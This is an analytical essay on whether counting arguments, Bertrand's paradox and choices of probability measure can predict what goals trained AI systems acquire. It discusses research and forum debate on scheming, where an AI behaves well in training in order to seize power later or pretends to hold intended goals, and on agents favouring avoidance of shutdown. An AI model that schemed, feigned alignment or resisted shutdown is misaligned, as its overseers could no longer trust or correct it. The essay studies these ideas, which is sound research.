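Drory (2015) derived Bertrand's other answers from the same symmetries in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*. Suppose each straw is attached to a dart. We throw the dart at the circle and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays in the same place but the chord changes. The distribution of darts can stay the same only if equal areas are equally likely to be hit, so the probability is 1/4.

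In another of Drory's procedures, somebody spins a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circle, then spins it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The problem doesn't specify which way the person faces for either spin, so both angles must be uniformly distributed, and the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3. Drory tested this answer by standing a pointed stick on a randomly chosen point of a circle and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords, or 34%, were longer than the triangle's side.

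So requiring that the answer stay the same when the circle moves imposes a different mathematical condition for each procedure. Drory still considers Jaynes's method useful for calculating a distribution once someone has chosen the procedure.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel made a related objection in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007). A straw on the floor is part of a line that can cross many circles, so tossing straws links the chords of one circle to those of another. Bertrand asked about a chord of a single circle, and his question doesn't require that link. Shackel concluded that Jaynes had solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's.

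Another candidate is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. On a finite list with no other information, it gives every item equal weight. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom) finds that it solves Bertrand's chord problem no better than the principle of indifference does and leads to a new paradox. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (Gyenis and Rédei, 2015) interprets Bertrand's result as a proof that relabelling does not preserve uniform measures.

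Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, built a formal logic and used it to state the principle of indifference exactly. Roughly, if we can swap names in a problem without changing what we know, the probabilities must stay the same. For Bertrand's chords, this requires only that we treat all directions alike, which is consistent with every answer from 0 to 1.

Swanson also shows that merely naming a quantity can change what the principle implies. The principle implies nothing about a single unknown number *c* between 0 and 1. But if we define *d* = 1 − *c* and forget which number came first, it implies that *c* has a 50% chance of being below 1/2. With a different definition of *d*, it implies that *c* has a 50% chance of being below 1/3. Swanson argues that the definition changes the problem, which now has two unknown numbers and no way to tell which is the original.

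The agent that gives human welfare a weight *w* and paperclips 1 − *w* already has such a pair. If we have no reason to treat the two concerns differently, *w* is above 0.9 as often as below 0.1. This symmetry allows the share of goals with *w* above 0.9 to be anything from 0 to 50%.

### Cubes, wine and water

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler puzzle than Bertrand's in the chapter *Indifference* of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If instead all face areas from 0 to 4 cm<sup>2</sup> are equally likely, the probability is 1/4, and if all volumes from 0 to 8 cm<sup>3</sup> are equally likely, it is 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that we could go on with the fourth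 power of the edge, the fifth, and so on.

Following Jaynes, we might look for a density with the same form whether we describe the cubes by edge, area or volume. A density proportional to 1/*x* for the edge is also proportional to 1/*x* for the area and the volume. But its integral near zero is infinite, so it can't be a probability measure unless we set a minimum size. With a minimum edge of 0.1 cm, the probability that the edge is at most 1 cm is 77%. With a minimum of 0.001 cm it is 91%, and it approaches 100% as the minimum shrinks.

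Jaynes did not see how to apply his method to an older puzzle about wine and water. A mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3. Replacing wine with human welfare and water with paperclips gives the problem of choosing between *w* and the ratio (1 − *w*)/*w*. Jaynes suspected that such problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can have all the symmetries they require.

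### What the symmetries of goals would be

The question of what share of all goals is acceptable also doesn't specify labels for the outcomes, or units or a zero point for utilities. A follower of Jaynes would therefore require permutation symmetry, so that relabeling the outcomes makes no difference. Multiplying utilities by a positive number or adding a constant should make no difference either. Many priors meet both requirements, including the four that give shares of cautious agents ranging from 5.3% to 18.2%.

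The question also leaves open how finely to describe outcomes. Splitting extinction into variants changes the share that permutation symmetry gives to survival, so no prior can be symmetric over both the shorter and the longer list, and somebody has to decide which list is right. Müller found that the prior can't be made independent of the programming language either.

In physics, experiments have settled a choice of this kind that the principle of indifference could not. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we treat the particles as distinct, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and they share a state in two. If they also can never share a state, there is only one arrangement. Giving all arrangements equal weight makes the probability of a shared state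 1/2, 2/3 or 0, respectively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second count and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first.

Jaynes expected real straws to follow his distribution because the person tossing them has little control. AI developers are trying to control which goal a system ends up with, so anyone who applies his reasoning to goals needs evidence that developers have hardly any control over that goal.

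### Jeffreys's prior

In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whatever coordinates we use. The rule requires a statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown quantity. The model determines the *Fisher information* *I*(*x*), which measures how well the observations distinguish *x* from values very close to it. Jeffreys's prior has a density proportional to √*I*(*x*).

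If we relabel *x* as *y*, the Fisher information becomes *I*(*x*)(*dx*/*dy*)<sup>2</sup>. Its square root is √*I*(*x*) |*dx*/*dy*|, which is also what we get by converting the old density, √*I*(*x*), to the new label. Two people who describe goals with different numbers but use the same model will therefore agree on the acceptable share.

They may disagree if they have different models. The table applies Jeffreys's rule to *w*, with goals acceptable when *w* is above 0.9.

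| What we observe about the agent | Where the prior puts most weight | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement of *w* with a normally distributed error of fixed size | Nowhere in particular | 10% |
| Whether it spends each dollar on welfare, which it does with probability *w* | Near 0 and 1 | 20% |
| Whether it gives a prize to welfare or to paperclips, usually choosing the one it values more | Near 1/2 | 0.7% |

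In the last row, the agent chooses welfare with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(2*w* − 1)</sup>). Agents with *w* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.9 both choose welfare nearly every time, so their choices hardly distinguish them. The choices are most informative about agents with *w* near 1/2, and the rule gives those agents the most weight.

The measure even depends on when we stop watching the agent. In the second row, we watch it spend a fixed number of dollars. If we instead watch until it first spends a dollar on welfare, the density becomes proportional to 1/(*w*√(1 − *w*)). The area under this curve near *w* = 0 is infinite, so we no longer get a probability measure.

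To apply Jeffreys's rule to the goals of a real AI, we would need a model of how each goal affects what we observe, and there is no agreed model. Suppose one number describes how an AI behaves during training, and another describes what it would do if it could take control. If we observe only its training, the second number doesn't affect the data. With several unknowns, Jeffreys's rule uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is zero everywhere in this case. The rule therefore gives no prior over the two numbers, although the second matters most for the risk of a takeover.

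### The reply that every reasonable measure agrees

If no measure stands out, it might be enough that all the plausible ones agree. In the dispute over Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments, one participant granted that counting always requires a measure, but claimed that AIs would care about something other than human values under every measure that seems reasonable or that people can define reasonably well.

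This answered someone who thought that counting adds nothing once we weight the possibilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value of its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The participant replied that we can still count possibilities if we multiply by their relative probabilities.

A longer exchange followed a 2026 post that applied Bertrand's paradox to AI risk. The post's author compared choosing a measure to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about fourteen times as large.

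A commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because there are many measures we could choose and almost none of them gives much weight to minds that value human happiness. The commenter gave the example of a language model with a quadrillion layers. Some of the possible settings of its weights would produce a superintelligence, the commenter said, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. Making friendly ones likely would require building very specific information into the distribution over settings.

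The author called the claim about measures a counting argument about counting arguments, but thought that random weights were a fairly reasonable starting point. The author answered with an analogy to biology. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. We don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that just as easily produces AIs that don't kill us, so the author wanted people to study the process.

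The commenter and the author nearly agreed by the end. The commenter accepted that people should study the process, but maintained that counting provides some evidence in the meantime, just as a growing mole is worrying before a doctor has examined it. The author agreed, but added that the evidence is weaker the less the count resembles how developers train real systems.

They also disagreed about whether to assign a probability at all. Critics of the principle of indifference sometimes say that complete ignorance calls for a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, and the author leaned towards this view. The commenter asked whether the author would take a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, supposing the result wouldn't affect the people betting. Refusing seems absurd, and the commenter thought that accepting implies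 a probability. But accepting only implies that the chance of survival is above about one in a hundred billion, which leaves a very wide range.

### What "reasonable" has to exclude

To claim that *almost all* measures make acceptable goals rare, we need a measure over measures. Shackel examined this idea as "meta-indifference", or averaging over all the probability measures we have no reason to distinguish. He found no natural way to weight them, so Bertrand's paradox recurs when we choose a measure over measures.

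We can see this with the labels *w*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* runs from 0.01 to 100. A flat density over each label gives one measure for each value of *k*, and acceptable goals are a minority when *k* is below 6.58. If all values of *k* are equally likely, acceptable goals are a minority under only 7% of these measures. If we write the same labels as *w*<sup>1/*j*</sup>, with *j* also running from 0.01 to 100 and all values of *j* equally likely, acceptable goals are a minority under 99.9% of them.

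So the claim has to be about *every* reasonable measure, and "reasonable" must exclude a lot, including the flat density over the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*), which made 99.1% of goals acceptable, and the list that split the one acceptable outcome into 91 variants. Excluding them because they make acceptable goals common would assume the conclusion. A principled definition has to say which differences between goals matter, and proposals tend to have trouble doing this. Schwarz notes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the tricky part of the principle of indifference is explaining which kind of similarity justifies giving two propositions equal probability.

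The commenter's test was whether a measure has specific information built in. *Relative entropy* makes this precise by measuring, in bits, how far one distribution is from a reference distribution. If the reference gives acceptable goals a share of about one in a million (2<sup>−20</sup>), any distribution that gives them a half is at least 9 bits away. The same is true of unacceptable goals if the reference makes them equally rare. The test therefore favours the commenter only if the reference already makes acceptable goals rare.

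We can instead define a reasonable measure as one with a short description, which doesn't mention acceptability at all. Suppose a program of *b* bits turns coin flips into goals with the probabilities that the measure gives them. A random string of bits begins with this program with probability 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, and the rest of the string then draws a goal from the measure. The algorithmic probability of the acceptable set is therefore at least 2<sup>−*b*</sup> times its share under the measure. In other words:

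share under the measure ≤ 2<sup>*b*</sup> × algorithmic probability of the acceptable set

This strengthens the reply. Suppose the acceptable set has an algorithmic probability of 2<sup>−4,254</sup>, as in the example that allowed errors in a tenth of the bits. Then acceptable goals are rare under every measure that can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer, with a share of at most 2<sup>−3,254</sup>.

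However, the bound is useless if even one acceptable goal has a short description, because a measure with a short description can put all its weight on that goal. The definition also excludes any measure that takes millions of bits to describe, even though an accurate account of what training produces might need that many because of the training data.

In an earlier discussion, a defender of the rarity claim compared it to a guess about the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. If someone shows us a map of the planet's surface, we can be confident that the surface doesn't match it, even though planets don't form by uniform random draws. A critic replied that nobody understands goals well enough to say that all but a very small region of them lead to disaster. The critic thought that anyone who says this is assuming that AIs will by default have unbounded goals about the state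 of the world.

The comparison works well for an exact map, but not for a feature such as having an ocean, which very different maps can share. Whether being acceptable is more like matching an exact map or more like having an ocean depends partly on how much error an acceptable goal can contain.

### What survives a change of labels

Some statements about the size of a set stay true under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

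A set with fewer dimensions than the space around it has size zero under every density, so the probability that *w* is exactly 1/2 is zero whichever label has the flat density. The agent that maximizes *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* gives people nothing for every *w* except possibly 1/2, so its 0% does not depend on coordinates. The 44% for the agent that maximizes *a*<sup>*w*</sup>*b*<sup>1−*w*</sup> does depend on them.

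A single exact requirement reduces the size of the set of acceptable goals to zero. If an agent has three concerns with weights that add up to 1, its possible goals fill a triangle. If a goal is acceptable only when the first two weights are exactly equal, the acceptable goals form a line across the triangle. That line has no area, even though the third weight can vary.

All three of Bertrand's methods for choosing a random chord give diameters a total probability of zero, because it takes two numbers to specify a chord and only one to specify a diameter. Shackel overlooked this when he rejected the random-midpoint method because it gives diameters, which all share one midpoint, zero probability. He repeated the objection in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024).

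An exact match with human values therefore has probability zero under every density, but so does an exact match with any other single goal, including a paperclip maximizer's. The result doesn't apply to priors that give a single point positive probability. If a programmer sets *w* to 0.5, the probability that *w* is exactly 0.5 is 1. A computer that stores *w* in 16 bits can represent at most 65,536 values, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/65,536 or more.

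If some acceptable goal stays acceptable when it is changed slightly in any direction, the acceptable set has a positive size under every density that is positive everywhere. We can't say more without choosing a density, because relabeling the goals can move the share anywhere strictly between 0 and 100%.

Raising the standard cannot increase the acceptable share under any measure, because every goal that meets a 90% standard also meets a 50% standard.

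We can also compare two densities at the same goal. Relabelling multiplies both by |*dx*/*dy*|, so their ratio stays the same. In the table, we start with the density 2*w* in the coordinate *w*, convert it correctly to the coordinate *w*/(1 − *w*), and answer the same questions in both. The last row compares this density with a second density, 2(1 − *w*).

| Question | Using *w* | Using the ratio |
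|---|---|---|
| How probable is a *w* above 0.9? | 19% | 19% |
| Which goal has half the probability on each side? | *w* = 0.71 | *w* = 0.71 |
| Where is the density highest? | *w* = 1 | *w* = 1/3 |
| What is the average? | *w* = 0.67 | infinite |
| How does the density at *w* = 0.9 compare with that at *w* = 0.1? | 9 times as high | 1/9 as high |
| How does the density 2*w* compare with 2(1 − *w*) at *w* = 0.9? | 9 times as high | 9 times as high |

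So two people who agree on a prior but use different coordinates can disagree about which goal is "most likely" if they go by the height of the curve. But if the two densities in the last row describe the results of two training methods, they will still agree that the first method favours goals near *w* = 0.9 nine times as strongly as the second.

By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the density at each goal by a factor proportional to how probable the observation would be if the agent had that goal. Relabelling the goals doesn't change these factors, so people can agree on how much an observation favours one goal over another even if they start with different priors.

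## Using the fraction to predict what an AI will want

Suppose people agreed on a goal space, a standard and a measure, and found that one goal in a million is acceptable. They would still need an assumption about how an AI gets its goal to conclude that the goal will almost certainly be unacceptable. The share of acceptable goals equals the probability that the AI gets one only if the process that gives the AI its goal weights goals the same way the measure does. In a lottery, the share of winning tickets equals the probability of drawing one because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn.

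The match doesn't have to be exact, as long as the extra weight the process gives to acceptable goals, compared with the measure, is limited. But that limit has to be justified by how developers train AI systems. They mostly use *gradient descent*, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps that tend to improve its performance on the training data.

### A parody about addition

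Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* had set out the argument. According to the argument, an AI that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting the very thing that training rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps it survive to pursue that goal. The argument concludes that "more" schemers than non-schemers score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

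Belrose and Pope wrote a parody with the same structure. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. The parody's conclusion is that training will probably produce a memorizer, because there are "more" of them.

The parody's example is a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> possible functions. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions answer all of them correctly. Of those, roughly one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> also gets more than half of the remaining problems right. By the parody's reasoning, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but real networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen.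 The same reasoning implies that larger networks should do worse on new examples because they can express more functions, but they usually do better.

Networks can represent the bad functions, as other researchers had already shown by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5%, even though many bad networks had weights close to theirs.

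Belrose and Pope say both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to the die's orientation instead, it predicts that dice will often come to rest on a corner.

The parody shows that giving all functions equal weight is a terrible way to predict what training produces. Belrose and Pope also put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so this figure has to rest on other evidence. They point out, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. A schemer, by contrast, would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

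### Car parts and restaurants

Carlsmith had described the argument that Belrose and Pope attacked, but he did not fully accept it. He calls it the "strict" counting argument and doubts its last step because it treats training as a uniform draw from all the AIs that score well.

Gyges has the same doubt about the broader claim that good goals are a narrow target. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build. The difficulty depends on the builder's *selection power*, meaning how strongly the process can favour some results over others. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, note that very few of them work, and leave out natural selection. The argument about scheming is more careful because it accounts for training's selection for high scores and covers only the AIs that get them.

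Even so, training may easily arrive at a non-scheming goal when scheming goals far outnumber non-scheming ones. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining goals, 100 additional steps are enough to single out the non-scheming goal, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This works only if non-schemers have some advantage that training can act on. One possible advantage is that they don't spend effort on scheming that could go toward the task.

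Carlsmith finds a "hazy" argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so we should give scheming substantial probability unless we have a strong reason to expect otherwise. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if each cuisine is. Carlsmith wouldn't settle on either figure, but he would be surprised if someone who knew nothing about Bob's tastes were confident that Bob hadn't eaten Chinese food.

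Belrose and Pope object that this still spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways", and that there are also many ways to memorize. Carlsmith replies that a person who knew nothing about machine learning should have taken seriously the possibility that networks would memorize, even though that turned out to be wrong. Learning that networks avoid memorizing counts against scheming only if whatever steers training away from memorization also steers it away from schemers. That isn't obvious, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, and in that sense generalizes perfectly well.

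This is a reasonable defence of taking scheming seriously, but it no longer depends much on the fraction. The hazy argument leads to about the same answer whether there are a thousand times as many scheming goals or 2<sup>100</sup> times as many.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that counting functions fails and used an example of points on a line to show this, but he said that his own arguments counted programs or network weights.

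Turner disagreed, pointing out that Hubinger's count of essentially one AI with its developers' goals built in can't be a count of weights, because rearranging a network's internal units gives different weights with the same behaviour. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk. More importantly, they agree that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to carry out the count.

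Turner concludes that the existing counting arguments provide almost no evidence that AIs will scheme. To repair them, someone would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He adds that an argument may be wrong and have no better version.

His claim covers only AIs that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy.

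### Whether an AI has a goal to draw

A defender of counting might say that the argument works for goals even though it fails for functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that we apply indifference only to quantities that explain the others. If an AI had a separate "slot" for its goal, and all its behaviour followed from that goal, this rule might allow indifference over goals but not over behaviour, in which case the parody would not refute the argument about goals.

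Belrose and Pope reject both the rule and the slot. They think behaviour comes first and a goal is a way of summarizing it. They also expect training to avoid a separate slot, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that its actual task doesn't need.

They add that we might learn little about what a system does from its internal objective. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would find one that happens to fool the second network, rather than blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits. The chosen plan might have the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

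Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain behaviour in people. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans as people do could have goals in the same sense. Belrose and Pope's side replied that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals. They had wanted to rule out a fallback argument for readers who still accepted some form of indifference. Even if an AI had a goal slot, somebody would still have to choose a measure over its possible contents or find out how training fills it.

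Thorstad makes a similar objection to theorems about permuted goals, such as the result that most permuted copies of a goal favour avoiding shutdown. The natural way to turn that result into a warning is to say that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted copies instead.

Thorstad tests this on himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping these values would produce someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Thorstad doesn't believe he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and genes. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, yet it lowers the share of permutations of his values in which helping comes first. That share is a quarter when the crimes are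 robbery, blackmail and murder, and 1% when there are 99 crimes.

The example shows that permuted copies can be a poor guide to the values an agent might have had. It doesn't show whether an AI would resemble Thorstad in this respect. He thinks a superintelligent AI's moral learning and training data could be far from perfect and still lead it to prefer shutting down over disempowering humanity. But an AI could understand why people prefer this without preferring it itself.

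### How far training must depart from the measure

A small fraction does imply something about any process that reliably gives acceptable goals, which is that the process must differ greatly from the measure. Relative entropy says by how much. Suppose acceptable goals have a share *p* under a reference measure *P*, and a process *Q* produces them with probability *q*. The relative entropy *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*(*g*)/*P*(*g*)) over goals *g* that the process produces. Treating all acceptable goals as one item and all other goals as another can't increase it, so:

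*D*(*Q*‖*P*) ≥ *q* log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Let *p* be 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. If the process always gives an acceptable goal, the right-hand side is 1,000 bits. If it does so half the time, the first term is 499.5 and the second is almost exactly −0.5, for a total of 499 bits. If it does so 1% of the time, the total is about 10 bits.

These minimums are achievable. Suppose a process tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the process draws from only the acceptable goals, and if it lands tails, it draws from all goals. Both draws use the reference measure's proportions. This process is 499 bits from the reference.

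A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about as much as one sentence of ordinary text. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard it is to produce an acceptable goal. If we set 1,000 switches at random, the probability that they are all off is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, but a person with a master switch can turn them all off every time. So if the share is tiny, something must cause an AI to have an acceptable goal, but that cause may still be easy to provide.

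Even people who find counting arguments persuasive can accept that training changes the odds of getting a friendly AI. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, one participant suggested, purely as an illustration, that a superintelligence with random weights has one chance in 10<sup>9,999</sup> of being friendly. They thought learning from text might raise this to 20%, and later training to 50%. Going from the first figure to the last takes at least 16,600 bits, or about two kilobytes. The participant thought almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the odds.

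The number of bits also depends on the reference measure. The table uses the agent that gives human welfare a weight of *w* and paperclips a weight of 1 − *w*, and a goal is acceptable when *w* is above 0.9. Wherever a label uses the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*), the ratio again runs from 1/1,000 to 1,000.

| Label with a flat density | Acceptable share | Minimum bits if goals are always acceptable | Minimum bits if they are acceptable half the time |
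|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed ratio (1 − *w*)/*w* | 0.011% | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Weight *w* | 10% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Logarithm of *w*/(1 − *w*) | 34% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) | 99.1% | 0.01 | 2.4 |

The process and the goals are the same in each row. In the last row, acceptable goals are so common under the reference that a process has to depart further from it to produce them only half the time than to produce them every time. If we take the process itself as the reference, the departure is always zero.

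The addition example shows how misleading a badly chosen reference can be. If all functions have equal weight, a process that reliably learns to answer most problems is at least 614 million bits away from the reference. The answers to the 992 training problems contain only about 14,000 bits, so the data can't account for a gap that size. Most of the gap exists because neither networks nor gradient descent behaves anything like a uniform draw of functions.

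### Data that bear on the goal

Training data for a large language model contain vastly more than 1,000 bits, but most of those bits might have nothing to do with the model's goal. The prediction depends on how strongly the data favour acceptable goals over others. Suppose training works like Bayesian updating, and each episode multiplies the odds of an acceptable goal by the same factor. The table shows how many episodes it takes to raise the odds from 1:2<sup>1,000</sup> to 1:1.

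| Factor for each episode | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | about 70,000 |
| 1.0001 | about 6.9 million |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Even very weak evidence is enough if there is plenty of it. But if an acceptable goal and an unacceptable one lead to the same behaviour in every episode, the factor is 1, and more such episodes make no difference.

An experiment with a video game shows both cases. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The two goals earned the same score in every training episode. Putting the coin in random places in only about 2% of episodes was enough to fix the problem.

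In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant cited this result as evidence against counting. The AI learned to go for the coin, even though a great many strange rules would also have fit the corrected training data.

Steve Byrnes replied that a more capable AI could do well in training with any goal by pretending to have the intended one. For such an AI, the factor is 1 in every episode, so training does not change the odds. Byrnes agreed that the game-playing AI was far too simple to pretend, and he was not sure that this is a good way to think about today's best language models either.

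If Byrnes is right, the argument from counting goals is strongest when an AI can already pretend and has a reason to. Even then, we need the odds at the point when it first becomes able to pretend, which earlier training will have shaped. A measure chosen without reference to that training doesn't provide those odds.

Another approach starts from the selection process instead of a list of goals. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a description of how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, with no claim about the mechanism inside. A motivation can be as simple as wanting code to have a closing bracket after each opening one. This is close to Belrose and Pope's view of goals, but the problem remains. Some people predict that powerful AIs will want reward for its own sake, others predict a mixture of habits tied to particular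 contexts, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. According to the model, the justification for all three predictions is that an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that training reinforces.

A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once the AI is in use. It also notes that the model leaves out an important factor, which is how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them. Even an accurate account of what training selects might therefore not predict what the AI ends up wanting.

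### Random weights and trained weights

Researchers have tested something close to the missing premise for measures on network weights, called the *volume hypothesis*. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that gradient descent finds networks with a given level of performance on new data about as often as random choice would among the weights that fit the training data. If the same were true of goals, we could use a count over weights to predict what training produces.

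In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested it on small image classifiers whose weights are all either +1 or −1. They treated all settings of the weights as equally likely. Drawing settings at random until one fits hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings classify all the training images correctly and how well those settings do on new images. The table gives results for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%.

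| Training images | Typical accuracy of random weights that fit them | Average accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

A count over weights is a poor guide to what gradient descent finds with 30 images and a considerably better one with 600, though even then gradient descent does much better than random weights. Across three networks and two collections of images, the gap between gradient descent and random weights generally shrank as the data grew. Among the exceptions was a deeper network, where the gap widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the number of digit images rose from 300 to 600.

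Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that how well random weights generalize can depend on a network's shape. Their networks multiply several tables of numbers together to reconstruct a hidden table from a few measurements. Their measure comes from drawing each weight independently from a distribution centred on zero, such as a bell curve. Random weights that fit the measurements do worse on the rest of the table as the networks get wider, until they are no better than weights drawn without looking at the measurements. They do better as the networks get deeper, until they are perfect, though this result needs a particular bell-curve measure and networks without nonlinear steps. In experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases.

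Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits under the distribution of initial weights. Training doesn't have to supply that many, because other regions with similar behaviour also count towards the total. Fan and colleagues make the same point about the volume hypothesis, which can hold even if each region is small, as long as there are many of them.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. They predicted that the poisoned network would end up in a smaller region, because functions that generalize badly should be more complicated, and it did. But its region was the larger of the two for much of training, and became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images fell well behind. They consider their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they don't know how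 close their estimates are to the true sizes. They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the chance that training arrives at particular weights is exactly proportional to the weights' prior probability and their fit to the data.

These experiments all measured performance on new examples, not goals. Scherlis and Belrose hope that methods like theirs could eventually help detect scheming, which would bring those methods closer to the count that Turner asked for. For now, the evidence suggests that a count over weights can roughly predict what training finds in some conditions but be badly wrong in others.

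Measuring the weights alone can't determine how much of weight space is acceptable, because whether a goal is acceptable also depends on the situations the AI will face and the standard people apply. Pakman and colleagues make a similar argument about generalization. They argue that volume, as a basic explanation of why networks generalize, is "either tautological or ill-defined", because how well a network generalizes depends on the examples used to test it as well as on the training set. They prefer to explain generalization by the tendency of networks to represent simple functions, which we can define without choosing a test.
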